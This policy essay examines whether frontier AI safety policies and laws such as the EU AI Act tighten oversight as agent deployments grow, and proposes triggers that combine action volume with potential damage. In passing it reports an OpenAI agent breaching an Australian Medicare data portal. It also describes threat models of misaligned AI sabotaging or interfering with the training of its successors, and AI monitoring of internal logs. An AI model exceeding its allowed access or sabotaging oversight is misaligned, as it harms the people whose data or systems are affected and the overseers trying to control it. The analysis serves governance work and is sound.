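The leading AI developers publish safety policies based on *capability thresholds*. A developer picks a dangerous ability, such as enabling someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer adds safeguards, such as stronger filters and better protection against theft of the model. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

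METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of the policies and safeguards on deployment in all twelve. The comparison covers nine elements, including how often companies test their models and when they would stop developing one, but none concerns the number of agents, customers or actions. NVIDIA's policy comes fairly close to addressing scale, because its risk categories depend on a model's intended use and autonomy as well as its capabilities, but they don't depend on how much the model is used.

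These thresholds make sense for the disasters the policies are meant to prevent. Having more users doesn't make a model able to help build a weapon, and if it already can, one malicious user may be enough. But models far below any of these thresholds can issue wrong refunds or leak customer records, and these failures happen more often as use grows.

Lawmakers have largely copied the approach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to define risk levels by capability and lets them add "other suitable metrics". A developer could therefore add a level based on the number of daily actions, but the code doesn't require it.

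SB 53 requires only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework. Revenue roughly tracks how much customers use a model, but it would stay the same if a developer halved its prices and doubled its traffic.

### Where Anthropic's policy mentions use

The current version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. The two on chemical and biological weapons depend entirely on what a model can do.

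Use does matter for Anthropic's threshold on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out catastrophic sabotage. A system must meet all three conditions, and Anthropic gives no figure for heavy reliance. A retailer's 10,000 refund agents would probably never meet the last two. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because those could interfere with the training and testing of their successors.

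The remaining threshold concerns the automation of research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach double its normal pace, if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. A developer could reach this point partly by running more copies of a model it already has, so growth in internal use can trigger stricter measures. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

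Anthropic's plans at this threshold include "eyes on everything", a state in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. This would cover nearly all of the company's internal work, but nothing comparable covers customers' agents. The policy doesn't set a number of agents, customers or actions at which a safeguard has to change, so if customers ran ten times as many agents on the same model, the increase wouldn't by itself require any new protection.

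The increase might still appear in a risk report, which Anthropic promises every three to six months. These reports cover all its public models and some internal ones, including any it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The policy doesn't define "large-scale" either. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

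Agents' code changes on GitHub rose sixfold in six months. If use of Claude grew that fast, the activity described in one report could be about a sixth of the current level by the time the next report appeared. An earlier version of the policy had a more flexible schedule, with a full reassessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms) or six months of other improvements. A developer could apply the same idea to usage by reassessing its controls after six months or a fourfold rise in actions, whichever came first. At GitHub's rate of growth, the reassessment would come after about four and a half months.

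Anthropic has reason to concentrate on its own use, since its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that known kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use. But its commitments on internal use are fairly weak. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current version commits it to delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Many of the policy's strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

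Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects to the loss of the earlier commitments. He also says a separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic can rewrite the clauses that respond most directly to growing use, subject to its board's approval.

### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

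The EU AI Act bases most duties on a system's purpose. Its high-risk list includes recruitment, credit decisions and the pricing of life and health insurance (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A bank's loan agent is therefore high-risk even if it handles ten applications a month, while an online shop's refund agent generally isn't, even if it handles ten million requests. Since August 2026, however, the shop's customers have had a right to know that they are dealing with AI.

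Three articles of the Act matter most for oversight of high-risk systems:

- Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) to design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer also has to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.
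- Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on how the system performs after release.

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties don't limit how many decisions one person may oversee. Suppose a bank gives one trained employee 160 hours a month to oversee its loan agent. The employee has about 58 seconds for each application at 10,000 applications a month, and less than six seconds at 100,000. A regulator could argue that the employee no longer has the "necessary support", or that the oversight no longer meets Article 14's requirement to suit the context of use. But the bank could reply that the Act sets no numerical limit.

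According to National Law Review, a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for the high-risk list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts follow on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the new dates apply to deployers as well as providers.

Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for the Act, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

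Article 72, which contains the monitoring duty, is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it probably has little practical effect until they apply because they include the definition of a high-risk system. The amendment also made the duty less prescriptive. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that providers still need a monitoring system and a plan, but the Commission will publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027 instead of imposing a mandatory template. The Commission could use that guidance to ask providers to record how many decisions a system makes, which would help regulators see when a system's use has grown beyond what its oversight can handle.

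The transition rules contain a larger gap. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, this test applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. A company could launch a recruitment agent in November 2027, sell it to a hundred times as many employers over the next two years, and stay outside the high-risk rules as long as it didn't significantly change the design. The exemption is less generous for public authorities' systems. In practice, most agents change often enough that their makers may lose the exemption, but growth alone would not end it.

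The Act also gives relief to smaller companies. According to the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), all small and medium-sized providers should be able to use a simplified quality management system, an option previously reserved for the very smallest. The relief makes sense if small companies have small effects, but agents could let a company with 20 employees make 100,000 hiring recommendations a day, which it couldn't do before.

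### Ten thousand businesses or 45 million users

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, depend partly on how many users a model has. If the European Commission decides that a model poses "systemic risk", its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of registered end users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

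Reaching 10,000 businesses doesn't automatically trigger the stricter duties, because the Commission also considers other criteria, such as the model's size and abilities. The Act separately presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the most advanced models are well above that. The business-user criterion therefore matters mainly for a very popular model trained with less computation. It also treats a company with one agent the same as a company with 50,000 agents.

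The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, has a firmer threshold. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, has extra duties once the Commission designates it. It must assess its risks to society every year, take measures to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. Smaller platforms have only the basic duties, such as handling complaints about illegal content. Platforms publish their user numbers at least every six months, so the Commission can act before something goes wrong.

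Very large platforms also pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. Unusually, this gives the regulator more money as the number of large platforms grows. Funding for reviewers does not automatically increase when a company doubles its number of AI agents.

Even a simple count of users can lead to a dispute. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, challenged its designation, arguing that the count should include only the part of its site with other companies' products, which it estimated had about 30 million users. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025 and accepted a figure of more than 83 million, because Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen only its own products. Counting agents' actions would probably cause more disputes, since one tool call can change a single record or a thousand.

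These duties can already apply to some AI systems. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission supervises AI that is part of a very large platform or search engine, and the recitals justify this partly by "their reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". The platform's risk assessments and audits are the starting point for judging the AI. A shopping agent inside a marketplace with 50 million users would be covered. If the same developer sold the agent to 10,000 separate shops with 5,000 users each, the agent would reach as many people, but no shop would be anywhere near the threshold.

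### Advice on expanding gradually

Singapore's nonbinding framework for AI agents recommends a gradual rollout. A company might start with experienced users and less sensitive systems, watch what happens, and then extend the agent to other users and systems. The company would therefore check its controls each time it expands the agent's use. But the framework lets each company decide how well an agent has to perform before the next group gets it.

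The joint guidance from the six cybersecurity agencies, described earlier, applies from a company's first agent and doesn't become stricter as the company adds more. Following it does take more work as the number of agents grows.

In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of *control overlays* for AI, which are ready-made selections from its catalogue of security controls. One would cover the use of a single agent and another the use of several agents together. Under that proposal, a company would move to a different overlay if it connected its refund agent to a stock-ordering agent, but not if it went from one refund agent to 1,000 separate copies.

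### The Medicare breach

Incident-reporting rules take effect after a failure, whatever the size of the deployment. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

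The delay matters even when the damage is small. A government that hears about a breach within days can check its other systems for the same weakness, whereas after three months an attacker may already have found the weakness in them. Article 73 of the AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for the worst ones. The period generally starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can comply with the rule and still report very little.

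This also makes totals hard to interpret. The number of incidents that a regulator hears about is

reported incidents = actions × incidents per action × share reported

Suppose agents take 2 billion actions in one year and cause 20 incidents per billion, and companies report a quarter of them. The regulator receives ten reports. The next year, agents take 12 billion actions and cause ten incidents per billion, and companies report half. The regulator now receives 60 reports. Reports have risen sixfold and actual incidents have tripled, from 40 to 120, but the incident rate per action has halved. A regulator who saw only the reports could easily conclude that agents were getting much more dangerous. It could just as easily conclude that agents were getting safer if reports fell because companies had stopped looking for incidents.

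To tell these explanations apart, a regulator needs to know how many actions the agents took, much as aviation officials know how many flights took off. Platforms could supply at least part of this count. Microsoft already counts the agent activities that its auditing product covers, and a developer can count the tool calls its models request, even if it can't tell what resulted from them. It is harder to find out what share of incidents are reported. One way is to audit a random sample of deployments and check how many of the incidents in their logs were reported to the regulator.

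Even then, chance alone could look like a trend when there are few incidents. If a regulator receives four reports in one half-year and eight in the next, a split at least that uneven would happen about 39% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. Counting incidents by disclosure date can also mislead. The Medicare breach happened in the second quarter of 2026 but would count towards the third.

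### The argument about scale triggers

Supporters of stricter duties for companies whose agents do more can point out that volume is easier to measure than the alternatives. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated research twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". By METR's calculation, as Zinner reports, Anthropic's unpublished figures implied that progress was running at 1.97 times its normal pace, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. Two well-informed organisations could look at much of the same data and still be unsure whether the threshold had been crossed. In contrast, a platform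 that charges by use already knows roughly how much its customers' agents do.

Exposure also grows with volume, since more actions bring more failures at a constant failure rate. Large deployers can usually afford better controls too, because they spread the cost of building a monitor or measuring its miss rate over more work.

Opponents reply that most of this volume is harmless. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% looked irreversible. A rule based on total calls would depend almost entirely on the other 99.2%, so a company whose agents summarise millions of meetings would face more scrutiny than a hospital with one agent that adjusts drug doses. The rule could also discourage companies from using agents for dull, safe work, or encourage them to split a large deployment among subsidiaries.

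The Medicare breach partly supports the opponents, because it took only one agent. But whether a threshold would have applied depends on whose actions the rule counts. A threshold for each deployment might have missed that agent, while a threshold for all of a developer's agents combined would surely have covered OpenAI. Counting by developer or platform catches more, but it doesn't identify which of several million deployments deserves attention.

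Both sides are partly right. Volume helps us estimate how many ordinary failures to expect, but it doesn't reliably show where the worst one will happen.

### Counting volume and severity together

A combined trigger would make the threshold depend on how much damage an action could do. One way to set it is to decide how much expected damage per day is acceptable before stricter duties apply:

threshold in actions per day = acceptable damage per day / (failures per action × damage per failure)

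Suppose a regulator chooses £100 a day, and three in every million actions cause a failure that no control stops, as in the earlier example. The damage figures below are hypothetical.

| What a failure does | Damage per failure | Stricter duties begin at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts an error in a meeting summary | £10 | 3.3 million actions a day |
| Pays a wrong refund | £200 | 167,000 actions a day |
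| Deletes a customer database | £1 million | 33 actions a day |
| Shuts down a hospital's systems | £50 million | The first action |

The deployment of summarising agents can grow very large before the stricter duties apply, while an agent that could shut down a hospital is subject to them immediately. Those duties might include measuring the miss rate again, having a minimum number of trained reviewers, and publishing the number of actions and any incidents.

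The calculation is least reliable for the most serious actions. At 33 actions a day, a company takes about 12,000 in a year. If none of them fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate probably below 250 in a million, so the company can't confirm the rate of three in a million that its exemption depends on. It would be safer to apply the stricter duties to every agent that could do severe, irreversible damage, and to use volume only for the rest.

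Existing rules that combine criteria tend to require all of them at once. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI requires heavy reliance, extensive access and sufficient capability. California's duty to publish a framework requires high revenue and a model trained with a lot of computing power. Requirements like these exempt small companies, but they also exempt a dangerous system that few people use. To cover that system, a rule has to apply when either the volume or the possible damage is high enough.

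A company rating the damage its agent could do has an incentive to underestimate it to avoid the stricter duties. Basing the rating on the agent's permissions would make this harder. An agent used to summarise meetings would be rated as able to delete the customer database if it had permission to do so. The company could then move the agent to the lower category by removing that permission, which would make the agent safer whether or not anyone checks the rating.
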